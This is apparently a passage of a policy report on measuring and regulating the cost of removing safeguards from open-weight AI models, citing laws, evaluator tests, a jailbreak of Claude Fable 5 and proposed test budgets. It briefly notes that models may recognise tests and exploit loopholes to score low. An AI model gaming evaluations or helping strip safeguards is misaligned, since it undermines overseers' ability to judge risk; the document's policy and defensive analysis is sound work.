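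The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards on the company's more dangerous models to withstand persistent attempts at misuse by people with realistic access and resources. Anthropic could state "realistic" resources as a budget. Because it keeps the weights of its Claude models private, that budget would apply to jailbreaks, and the company could compare it with estimates like those of Timm and colleagues. The budget would be of little use for judging open-weight releases unless Anthropic began to release its weights.

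The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends levels of security for model weights, drawing on RAND's work, partly because a thief could strip out the safeguards. OpenAI made the same assumption about gpt-oss, but Google DeepMind applies it to weights it never meant to release. The cost of removing the safeguards could serve as a second barrier if the security failed. It would have to be large, because a few thousand dollars would not deter a group able to steal weights from Google.

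Meta's 2026 framework mentions monetary cost, so adding the cost of removing safeguards would require fewer changes there. But an attacker may also spend money on materials, equipment and laboratory space. Meta would have to separate the cost of removing the safeguards from the cost of the rest of the plan, because a high total could otherwise hide a removal cost of a few dollars.

Thinking Machines already counts "safeguard removability" as a factor in its future releases, and because it releases models in stages, it could require a minimum removal cost before moving to the next stage. For example, it could move a dangerous model from hosted fine-tuning to open weights only after attackers with a stated budget had failed to remove the safeguards on the company's own servers. Direct edits to the weights would need a separate test.

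The most specific figures, three months and $1 million, come from the 2024 policy of Magic, an American company that develops AI for writing software. Applied to safeguard removal, this limit would correspond roughly to RAND's level 3, the level of criminal groups. GLM-5.3, whose safeguards cost $4,400 to remove, would fall far short of it.

A developer could turn those two figures into a test by giving a skilled team three months and $1 million to defeat a model's safeguards before release. The developer would also have to set values for τ and κ. If the team failed, that would be much stronger evidence than a refusal rate that cheaper attacks would also fail, though it would not prove that all of them would. For a model like gpt-oss, the test would cost about a quarter as much as renting the chips for the training run.

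## What laws and public evaluators ask for

Neither the European Union, California nor the US federal government sets a minimum removal cost that a model must meet before release. The EU comes closest, because companies that sign its code of practice commit to safeguards that can withstand attack, including hostile fine-tuning. Several laws and bills contain figures in FLOP or dollars, but lawmakers chose them to determine which companies have duties, not how hard a safeguard should be to defeat.

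### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way.

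Independent experts drafted the safety part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. Companies must also account for their release strategy, so a company that publishes weights must consider attacks that customers of a hosted model cannot attempt.

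The chapter doesn't define "sufficiently". An appendix requires companies to test their safeguards under attack, and the tests must be more thorough the more a company's case for release depends on those safeguards. This allows both a worst-case rule and a removal-cost rule. A company that assumes attackers will remove the refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, has to show that the altered model is acceptable but needs to prove little about the refusals. If a company wants to publish a dangerous model on the grounds that its safeguards are hard to remove, it would have to test them in depth. The re-tests described earlier suggest few safeguards would pass.

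Neither Measure 5.1 nor the appendix gives an attack budget. The closest provision is in the rules for measuring a model's capabilities, which require testers to be at least as good at drawing out those capabilities as the people likely to misuse the model. If a scenario involves a criminal group with $50,000, the testers must be able to draw out any capability that group could. But the company writes the scenarios, so it chooses which attacker the testers have to match.

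The chapter is much more specific about theft. Companies must protect unpublished weights against several kinds of attacker, including outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This description is almost the same as RAND's level 3. The duty ends when a company publishes the weights, and it never applies to a model less capable than one that anyone can download. The chapter gives no comparable figure for attackers who try to remove the safeguards from published weights.

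Companies also have to plan for safeguards that weaken over time. They must leave a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards later, and list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must normally update their report to the regulator every six months. A company that relied on a removal cost of $100,000 could state how far that cost would have to fall before the risk became unacceptable. If it did, the company could do little more than update the report. Withdrawing or recalling the model, which the chapter includes among its remedies, would leave downloaded copies in circulation. Holding back the weights at first, which is one of the chapter's example safeguards, suits open-weight models better.

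The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. An open-source licence exempts a provider from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

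Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may leave out some open-weight models that matter and cover too many others. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the 2.1 million GPU-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b come to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. After OpenAI's test attack, that model outscored experts on long answers about creating biological threats. The Commission can add a model to the category individually, but the company wouldn't face a presumption that the model belongs there. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected the strictest duties to cover five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

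### Who answers for a modified model

Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result has in a sense released a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify that the law treats this person as the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

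Known attacks are far below that line. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used 305 million, so it took about 0.06% of the original computing. A third of the original training would be about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as the attack used. (Those research models are too small to count as general-purpose under the Commission's own criterion of 10²³ FLOP, so the comparison only shows the scale.)

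Those who modify a model often can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took. In that case, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The table compares these thresholds, and one from a Californian bill, with two attacks. All its calculations use assumed values of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and $2 per GPU-hour.

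| Line or attack | Computing (FLOP) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047: line for a modified model | 3 × 10²⁵ | $42 million |
| EU: fallback line for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.6 million |
| EU: a third of the training of gpt-oss-120b | 1 × 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| EU: fallback line for other general-purpose models | 3.3 × 10²² | $46,000 |
| Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's safeguards | 3.2 × 10²¹ | $4,400 |
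| Longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | $18 |

If GLM-5.3 counts as a model with systemic risk, Anthropic used about a thousandth of the compute that the fallback threshold allows. An experienced team would have used less than a third of what Anthropic used.

The European Commission set the line to decide who has to do the paperwork, so it had no reason to put it near the amount of computing needed to remove safeguards. A company that adapts a model for its own customers should not have to document the whole model as if it had built it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, their duties cover only the modification. The line is relative because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model, so a fixed line would have been stricter on people who modify large models.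 The Commission concedes in its guidelines that few modifications currently reach the line.

But removing safeguards is an unusual modification, since it can greatly increase a model's risk while using almost no computing. The person who does it might become a provider under the Commission's principle, but would not under the practical test. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says it will consider each case individually, so it could still act against someone who published an altered copy. This would be of limited use against an anonymous uploader, who is unlikely to file technical documentation.

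More importantly, the line may determine which modifications the original developer must consider. The Commission argues that the modifier should take over the duties above the line because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the systemic risk. It doesn't discuss modifications below the line, but its argument suggests that the developer should foresee those. The code supports this reading, because it lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of risk that companies must consider. On this reading, a developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk would have to include a $4,400 attack in its own assessment.

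California's legislature used a similar threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that never became law. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. This duty would also have covered modified versions of the model. The developer's safety plan would have had to explain how its tests addressed the risk that people would modify the model after training.

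Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on this responsibility for it. Otherwise, the original developer was meant to remain responsible. At the prices in the table, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million, so the computing threshold would have been the stricter of the two.

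Removing safeguards would almost always have stayed below that line, so the developer of an open-weight model would have had to consider what people could do with altered copies. The bill didn't specify how much removal would have to cost for a developer to meet the standard of reasonable care. A court might have considered what others had spent to remove safeguards from similar models, and a developer who knew it took only a few hundred dollars would have struggled to argue that refusal training was enough. Opponents objected that developers can't control what strangers do with published weights, and that the bill would discourage open releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main reason was that it regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous.

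### Transparency laws and the NTIA report

The US government considered restricting open weights at about the same time. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 defined "dual-use foundation models" by their dangerous capabilities, and included models even if their developers had added safeguards to block those capabilities. This definition is close to a worst-case rule. The order also directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study what happens when developers publish the weights of such models.

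In July 2024, the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It assessed marginal risk, described earlier, by comparison with hosted models and other existing technology. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, compare open-weight models with hosted ones, and keep the ability to act if the evidence changed. The government could have monitored removal cost, but it never turned the recommendation into a rule with a threshold. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

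California passed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops SB 1047's separate threshold for modified models and its duty of reasonable care. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, apply safeguards and judge whether those safeguards are adequate. They must follow it or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company sets its own standard of adequacy, but if it wrote a minimum removal cost into its framework, California could enforce that figure.

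Few open-weight releases would be subject to this duty. Training gpt-oss-120b took only about 3% of 10²⁶ operations, by the estimate above. Z.ai's models are among the most capable with open weights, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the amount at which the duty to publish a framework begins.

SB 53 also requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the state, including unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. It is unclear whether this covers removing safeguards from a model whose licence lets anyone modify it, although developers would have to report a catastrophe in any case.

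New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to test whether modifying the model could increase that risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53 by replacing the ban with requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents.

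### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government has once restricted access to AI models after learning that someone had got past a model's safeguards. The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 and which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected cybersecurity defenders.

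Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

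The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was narrow and gave access to nothing unusual. When the company tested other models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but outsiders could check its claim about the other models.

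No public account of the order mentions a measure of effort. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds as a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground depends on how much effort it took to find the bypass or how many people could have repeated it. The law firm describes applying export controls to hosted model access as novel, and one of Anthropic's customers challenged the order in court.

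As evidence of the effort needed to break Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic reported that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking them before release without finding a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, each thousand hours of this skilled work would cost $100,000. Timm and colleagues put the cost of one method of attack at more than $14,200, but not until July. Such evidence concerns universal jailbreaks, whereas the order followed a narrow one. Anthropic objected that recalling a model whenever someone finds a narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

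The Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the order on 26 June and lifted it on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

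A 99% block rate doesn't measure the cost of removing a model's safeguards. If each attempt cost $1 and had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would expect to spend $100 to succeed once. The real figure could be much higher, because the provider may notice repeated attempts and, according to Anthropic, the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The government published no estimate of what a determined attacker would have to spend, either when it imposed the order or when it lifted it.

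### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic drew the lesson that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5 returned, evaluators rate a jailbreak from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. They add up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
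- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort and skill it takes to use, once the attacker knows the technique
- how easily an attacker can find out about the technique.

The last two separate the effort of repeating an attack from the effort of obtaining it, much as the smart-card scale does. A higher score means an easier attack, the reverse of the smart-card scale. If the jailbreak provides nothing beyond existing tools, the rating is zero however easy it is to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw. A model that could find it in December 2021, before anyone else, would have been dangerous, but a model that finds it today does only what security scanners can already do. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, that bypass would also have rated zero.

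The scale is for jailbreaks of models with cyber skills, and it would work differently for an open-weight model. Once someone publishes an altered copy, anyone can find it and use it without special skill, so both effort scores would be at or near their maximum. Evaluators may also raise a rating if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, which is always true of downloaded weights. The rating would then depend almost entirely on what the model can do beyond existing tools, which is what a worst-case rule measures.

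### Federal policy on published weights

The US government shut down a hosted model over a narrow bypass, but it has not restricted open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove. In August 2026 the White House settled on a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit new hosted models for government review. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would be exempt. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The White House had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists which models it covers as an open question.

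Part of the explanation is that Commerce could send Anthropic a letter because Anthropic controlled access to its models and could switch them off, while no one has that control over GLM-5.3. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The voluntary framework has a similar limit, since a Chinese developer has little reason to seek the US government's goodwill.

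The US government has considered other measures against Chinese open-weight models. Axios lists a rule making American companies that hosted such models liable for security breaches, an official warning against using the models, and adding their developers to the Entity List, which would require a licence for access to American technology. None of these would have depended on removal cost. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was added to that list in January 2025 and was still able to develop and publish GLM-5.3. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that there were later calls to list Chinese open-weight developers for allegedly training their models on the outputs of American ones, but that the government had not done so by mid-October 2026.

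Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that a November rule on computing requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from training their best models on American chips in third countries. The records might also help an investigator trace a hostile fine-tuning run, but a run of 2,200 GPU-hours would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business use, and an attacker elsewhere wouldn't appear in the records.

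In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs for businesses in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### What public evaluators publish

CAISI and the UK's AISI are the main public bodies that test open-weight models. They have published a lot about what these models can do and how often they refuse, but very little about what it costs to remove the refusals.

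CAISI ran such a test for its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. The model answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models in the comparison did. It never refused during ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step without a stated malicious purpose.

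CAISI warns against concluding from these results that GLM-5.2 resists misuse fairly well when the request is plainly harmful. It tested only attacks through prompts, and it states that people who run the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, so they are at best an upper bound on the cost of misusing it. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, so the assessment contains neither a removal cost nor a full worst-case measurement.

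The second gap matters little for exploit-building, because tests of a model that never refuses already show what it can do. It matters more in biology, where CAISI measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. An altered copy would answer more questions, but the assessment does not show how useful those answers would be.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would follow malicious instructions hidden in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. This result remains useful after the weights are public, because the protection serves the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it.

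The two institutes assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a week after Moonshot released it as a hosted model and a few days before the company planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

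K3's removal cost for these tasks was therefore effectively zero before anyone outside Moonshot had the weights. The assessment came early enough to inform the decision to publish the weights, but Moonshot was free to ignore it because neither institute can block a release. The institutes also didn't have to say what result would have been too dangerous.

AISI has come closer to measuring effort in its work on hosted models, where it timed its own experts. It could also time them as they remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and record how much computing they use. Both figures would probably be very small for most current models, but they would give regulators a baseline for judging whether a new safeguard is better.

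## What a workable threshold would need

Safes and cryptographic keys have long been rated by how much work it takes to defeat them. The organisations that set these ratings had to decide who carries out the attack, what the attacker may use and what to do as attacks get easier. A removal-cost rule would require the same decisions.

### Safes: minutes with stated tools

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation, rates burglary-resistant safes under its standard UL 687. UL (2009) lists ten classes, most named after the tools used in the test and the number of minutes the safe withstood them. A TL-30 safe has withstood tools for 30 minutes. A TRTL-60X6 safe has withstood torches and tools for 60 minutes on all six sides, and the test for the top class adds explosives.

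Two people carry out each TL test, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. For a TL-30 rating they attack the door and front face, and a catalogue from the manufacturer AmSec lists the permitted tools, including carbide drills, power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The retailer Safe and Vault Store says the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of a set size through it. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, so a burglar who has to stop and change tools would need much longer than 30 minutes.

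The testers have blueprints and few burglars do, so the test includes a safety margin. But a TL-30 label doesn't cover attacks with a torch. If burglars start to use better tools, the owner has to buy a safe in a higher class. Insurance gives owners a reason to upgrade, since AmSec's catalogue lists different insurance classes for TL-15 and TL-30 safes.

### Keys: bits of work and a retirement date

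A cryptographic key is a secret number that locks and unlocks data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses CAISI, publishes ratings for keys. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* defines security strength by the number of operations it takes to break a key, and expresses it in bits. If an attacker can do no better than try every possible key, breaking a key of X bits takes on average:

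> 2^(X − 1) tries

Each added bit of strength doubles the work of breaking a key. Attackers have shortcuts for some algorithms, so those algorithms need longer keys for the same strength. A 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used algorithm, has a strength of only 112 bits.

NIST rates cryptographic keys using accepted estimates of how well the known attacks work, rather than by breaking the keys. It calls the resulting figures "estimated maximum" strengths. Like measured removal costs, they are upper bounds, and NIST warns that new attacks could make some algorithms completely insecure. It also notes that stealing a key from the system that holds it may take less time and money than a mathematical attack.

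Because attacks get cheaper, NIST also sets dates for phasing out weaker security strengths. Under the schedule reproduced in *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), 80-bit strength was acceptable through 2010, discouraged from 2011 to 2013, and forbidden for protecting new data from 2014 on, although people could still read data they had already protected that way. The schedule allowed 112 bits through 2030. According to Encryption Consulting, a 2024 NIST draft would raise the minimum to 128 bits at the end of 2030, which would multiply the attacker's work by 2¹⁶, or about 65,000.

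The dates can change. NIST had expected to forbid 112-bit public-key schemes from January 2031. Under a NIST table reproduced by NAESB, an energy standards body, it would now discourage 112-bit digital signatures after 2030 and forbid them only after 2035, because organisations need to switch to quantum-resistant algorithms during the same years. In its 2024 draft of *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, NIST also asked reviewers about its proposed retirement date for another group of functions.

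NIST advises choosing encryption strong enough to last for the expected lifetime of both the system and its data, because an attacker can store encrypted messages and decrypt them later. The closest parallel to a downloaded model is a message that an attacker has already copied. The owner can re-encrypt their own copy with a stronger key but can't change the attacker's copy.

### Where the comparison fails

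A burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe still needs time and tools to open the next, but an attacker who removes a model's safeguards once can share the result with everyone. The safe's thirty minutes of protection are also useful because an alarm can bring the police in that time, whereas nobody interrupts an attacker working on a downloaded model.

The incentives also differ. Someone who buys a safe loses money if it fails, and so has a reason to pay for a good rating. A misused model may harm people who are neither its developer nor its customers. A business choosing a model has little to gain from safeguards that are hard for a stranger to remove, and the market alone may not reward developers who build them.

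A cryptographic key's strength depends on a mathematical problem that researchers have attacked in public for decades. Safeguards in a model's weights have no similar basis, and outside testers have often needed only small changes to defeat ones that their developers thought durable. A key can also be made stronger by making it longer, which takes modestly more computing, but developers have no comparable way to strengthen a safeguard. Even the twentyfold gain from Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method equals only a little over four bits of key strength.

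### How large a margin

Planning for the end of the protected period, as NIST does, carries over well to open weights. Suppose removing a model's safeguards costs C₀ on the day of release, and the cost halves every h years. After t years it will be:

> C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the model stays dangerous for L years and attackers have a budget of B, the cost must still be at least B after L years. Putting t = L and rearranging gives the starting cost:

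> C₀ ≥ B × 2^(L/h)

A budget of $50,000 would cover nearly all the terrorist plots in Zhang's records. Over three years, yearly halving cuts the cost to an eighth, so it has to start at $400,000. If the cost halves every six months, it falls to a sixty-fourth and has to start at $3.2 million. The same budget gives these starting costs for other periods:

| Cost halves every | Dangerous for 1 year | Dangerous for 3 years | Dangerous for 5 years |
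|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $71,000 | $141,000 | $283,000 |
| 1 year | $100,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| 6 months | $200,000 | $3.2 million | $51 million |
| 3 months | $800,000 | $205 million | $52 billion |

No published figure for an open-weight model comes near $400,000. The highest computing cost is the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on GLM-5.3, as Vonk reports. That is about one ninetieth of $400,000 and one seven-hundredth of $3.2 million. It is also less than a tenth of the attacker's $50,000, so GLM-5.3 would fail even with no margin. The $4,400 excludes labour, but at $100 an hour the team would have had to work almost 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person, to bring the total to $400,000.

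Data could add to the total, but O'Brien and colleagues' biology datasets and tests cost roughly $200,000, only half of the lower requirement.

The formula's results are uncertain because nobody has measured h for a fixed model. The cost of removing safeguards may also drop suddenly. Rosati and colleagues' weight rewriting cut the training needed for an attack about elevenfold. Another discovery of that size would exceed the eightfold margin but not a 64-fold one.

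B could also be much higher. An online community might raise $1 million, which would increase the two starting costs to $8 million and $64 million. A requirement can be too high for any safeguard to meet. The $205 million in the table is comparable to the cost of developing a leading model, and few attackers would pay that much to alter someone else's model.

L depends on how quickly society can defend itself. Software companies can fix a flaw in weeks, though customers may take longer to install the fix. Defences against biological threats could take much longer. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic worries that a capable model could quickly help someone weaponise a dangerous virus, while building defences would take years even in the best case. After an open release, the developer can do nothing to shorten L.

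A regulator should accept a shorter L only when a comparable model is already available. A developer might argue for an L of only a few months because it expects a rival to publish an equally capable model soon. With yearly halving, an L of seven months would lower the required cost to about $75,000. But if every developer could count on the next one's safeguards being weak, none would have to build strong ones.

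### The parts of a rule

The table sets out an invented rule for dangerous biology:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability trigger | With refusals removed and extra training in biology, the model gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat |
| Success for the attacker | The protected model answers 50% of an undisclosed set of dangerous requests and keeps 95% of its general ability |
| Test budget | $400,000 for each class of attack, including labour and data |
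| Testers | Three outside teams with full access to the model |
| Classes of attack | Prompts, activations, fine-tuning and direct edits to the weights |
| Margin | Eight times an attacker's budget of $50,000 |
| Evidence to pass | No team succeeds against the protected model, and every team succeeds against an unprotected copy |

The trigger keeps harmless models out of the process. Tse and colleagues argue that it should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since more people can misuse them and the developer can't intervene. They sort models into three zones. In the green zone, even altered copies pose an acceptable risk, so the removal cost is irrelevant. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as staged release or access limited to approved users. A removal-cost test would be most useful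 in the yellow zone, as a condition for moving from restricted access to open weights. Tse and colleagues set no such condition and recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each source of risk.

To support a claim that removing a model's safeguards would cost at least $400,000, testers need to spend that much on each class of attack. If they spread $400,000 evenly over four classes, they spend only $100,000 on each and could miss an attack that costs $300,000. Tse and colleagues list eight kinds of tampering that a worst-case analysis should cover, including compressing a model and merging it with another one, so four classes are a minimum.

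Outside testers need at least as much help as UL's testers get from blueprints. Tse and colleagues call for audits with full access to a model's weights and internal states. The developer could also explain how it built the safeguard, so that testers could skip work that attackers would have to do themselves over the following years. This would give the test some safety margin without a larger budget. Few organisations could do the testing now. Casper and colleagues see a need for infrastructure to evaluate models at scale, partly because tampering tests take so much computing.

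Passing would show that capable people with stated resources tried and failed, as a TL-30 label does. It could not prove that every attack costs more than $400,000. The evidence would be stronger if the teams were likely to find an attack below that cost when one existed. If each team had a 50% chance of finding it, three independent teams would all miss it one time in eight. In practice, the teams would know many of the same methods, so the chance that all three miss it would be higher. Making each team attack an unprotected copy would show whether the team can remove ordinary safeguards at all.

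A pass would also need an expiry date. If someone later found a $5,000 attack on a safeguard, the regulator couldn't recall the models that used it, but it could stop developers from relying on that safeguard in new releases. NIST similarly forbids using a weak key to protect new data but lets people use it to read old data. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training data, later training, design or ability to use tools.

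Yearly attacks on models that had already passed would provide the missing measurements of h. If the cost of removing those models' safeguards fell faster than expected, the regulator could raise the margin for later releases.

### Developers could tune to the test

A developer who knows which attacks the testers will use can build a safeguard that stops those attacks and little else. This happened when Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster against a weakened attack.

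A rule can reduce this problem by fixing the budget and the definition of success while letting testers choose the method. UL's testers have to open the safe or cut through it, and they can study its design for weak points first. Model testers could similarly choose new attacks for each release and keep some of the dangerous requests secret. They would still miss what others in their field miss, which is one reason to add a margin.

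The capability test that starts the process could also give a misleadingly low result. Tse and colleagues note that advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test, so a model might score below the level that starts the process. Training the model in the dangerous subject before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, should make this less likely.

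### Published results could guide attackers

Attackers can learn where to look from a report that a particular class of attack defeats a safeguard for $2,000. The evaluator can limit this risk by publishing the class, budget and outcome and giving the details only to the developer and other testers. A safe's label similarly lists the break-in time and tools but not the method.

Under a release rule, most successful attacks would be on models that the developer then keeps private. The remaining danger is that the same method works on models already released. Publishing what it costs to remove those models' safeguards may add little to that danger. Altered copies of GLM-5.3, for example, were online weeks before Fasano and colleagues published their analysis.

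Secrecy would also make the estimates less credible. Estimates of cryptographic key strength are trusted largely because anyone can read and check the attacks behind them. Approved outside researchers could check the detailed results for models, but far fewer people would be checking than in cryptography.

### Small developers could not afford it

If three teams each had $400,000 for each of four classes of attack, they could spend $4.8 million in total, more than the estimated chip rental for gpt-oss-120b's training run. With the higher margin, the bill could reach $38 million. A large company could pay this for a leading model, but a university or start-up probably couldn't.

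*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sets out what a regulator would have to establish before demanding such a test: the minimum information that makes an evaluation worth doing, and whether a less burdensome one would be equally effective. For removal cost, testing in stages would save most of the money. Testers could start with $1,000 and increase the budget only if the safeguards held. One successful removal is enough to fail a model, so a developer whose safeguards came off for $1,000 would not have to pay for the remaining stages.

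Developers would need the expensive stages of testing only to publish a dangerous model whose safeguards had survived the cheap stages. Tse and colleagues propose simpler evaluations for models well below the frontier. Developers who couldn't pay for the full test could still offer hosted access or supervised downloads, and governments could fund testing for research groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves unresolved whether open-weight models should face special requirements or get exemptions. Özcan and colleagues consider developers who choose open release responsible for building safeguards that suit it.

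This reply is weakest for a small developer with a dangerous model, because the test costs about the same regardless of the developer's size. But the harm from misuse doesn't depend on that size.

### Other countries could ignore the rule

If one country holds back a model and a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable one with weak safeguards, attackers will use the published model. The first country's developers lose business, and its residents are protected only until that model is released.

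A public tester can measure a foreign model without the developer's consent once the weights are published. CAISI, for example, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release. Such a measurement can't prevent the release, but it shows whether a comparable model is already available and therefore whether a domestic rule still protects anyone.

There are also signs of common ground. Z.ai helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which accepts that some models should stay closed. Baptista and Chen report that the company added several protections to GLM-5.3, and quote a comment that Chinese practice on open-weight risk is becoming more sophisticated. Two of those protections, screening requests and monitoring the model's work, depend on whoever runs the model, so they would add little to the measured cost of removal. Developers in several countries could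 still adopt the same test and budget without waiting for a treaty.

The prospect of a foreign release does not make withholding pointless either. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders do, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After a year, open release has still added slightly more capability for adversaries than for defenders (0.68 against 0.61).

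When a comparable foreign model with weak safeguards is already public, blocking a domestic release at that level of capability would bring little protection. The regulator could then move the trigger up to the next level that no public model has reached. Because small increases in risk add up, before each such move the regulator should check what the public models can do together, including any help they give to people who would never have looked for a substitute.
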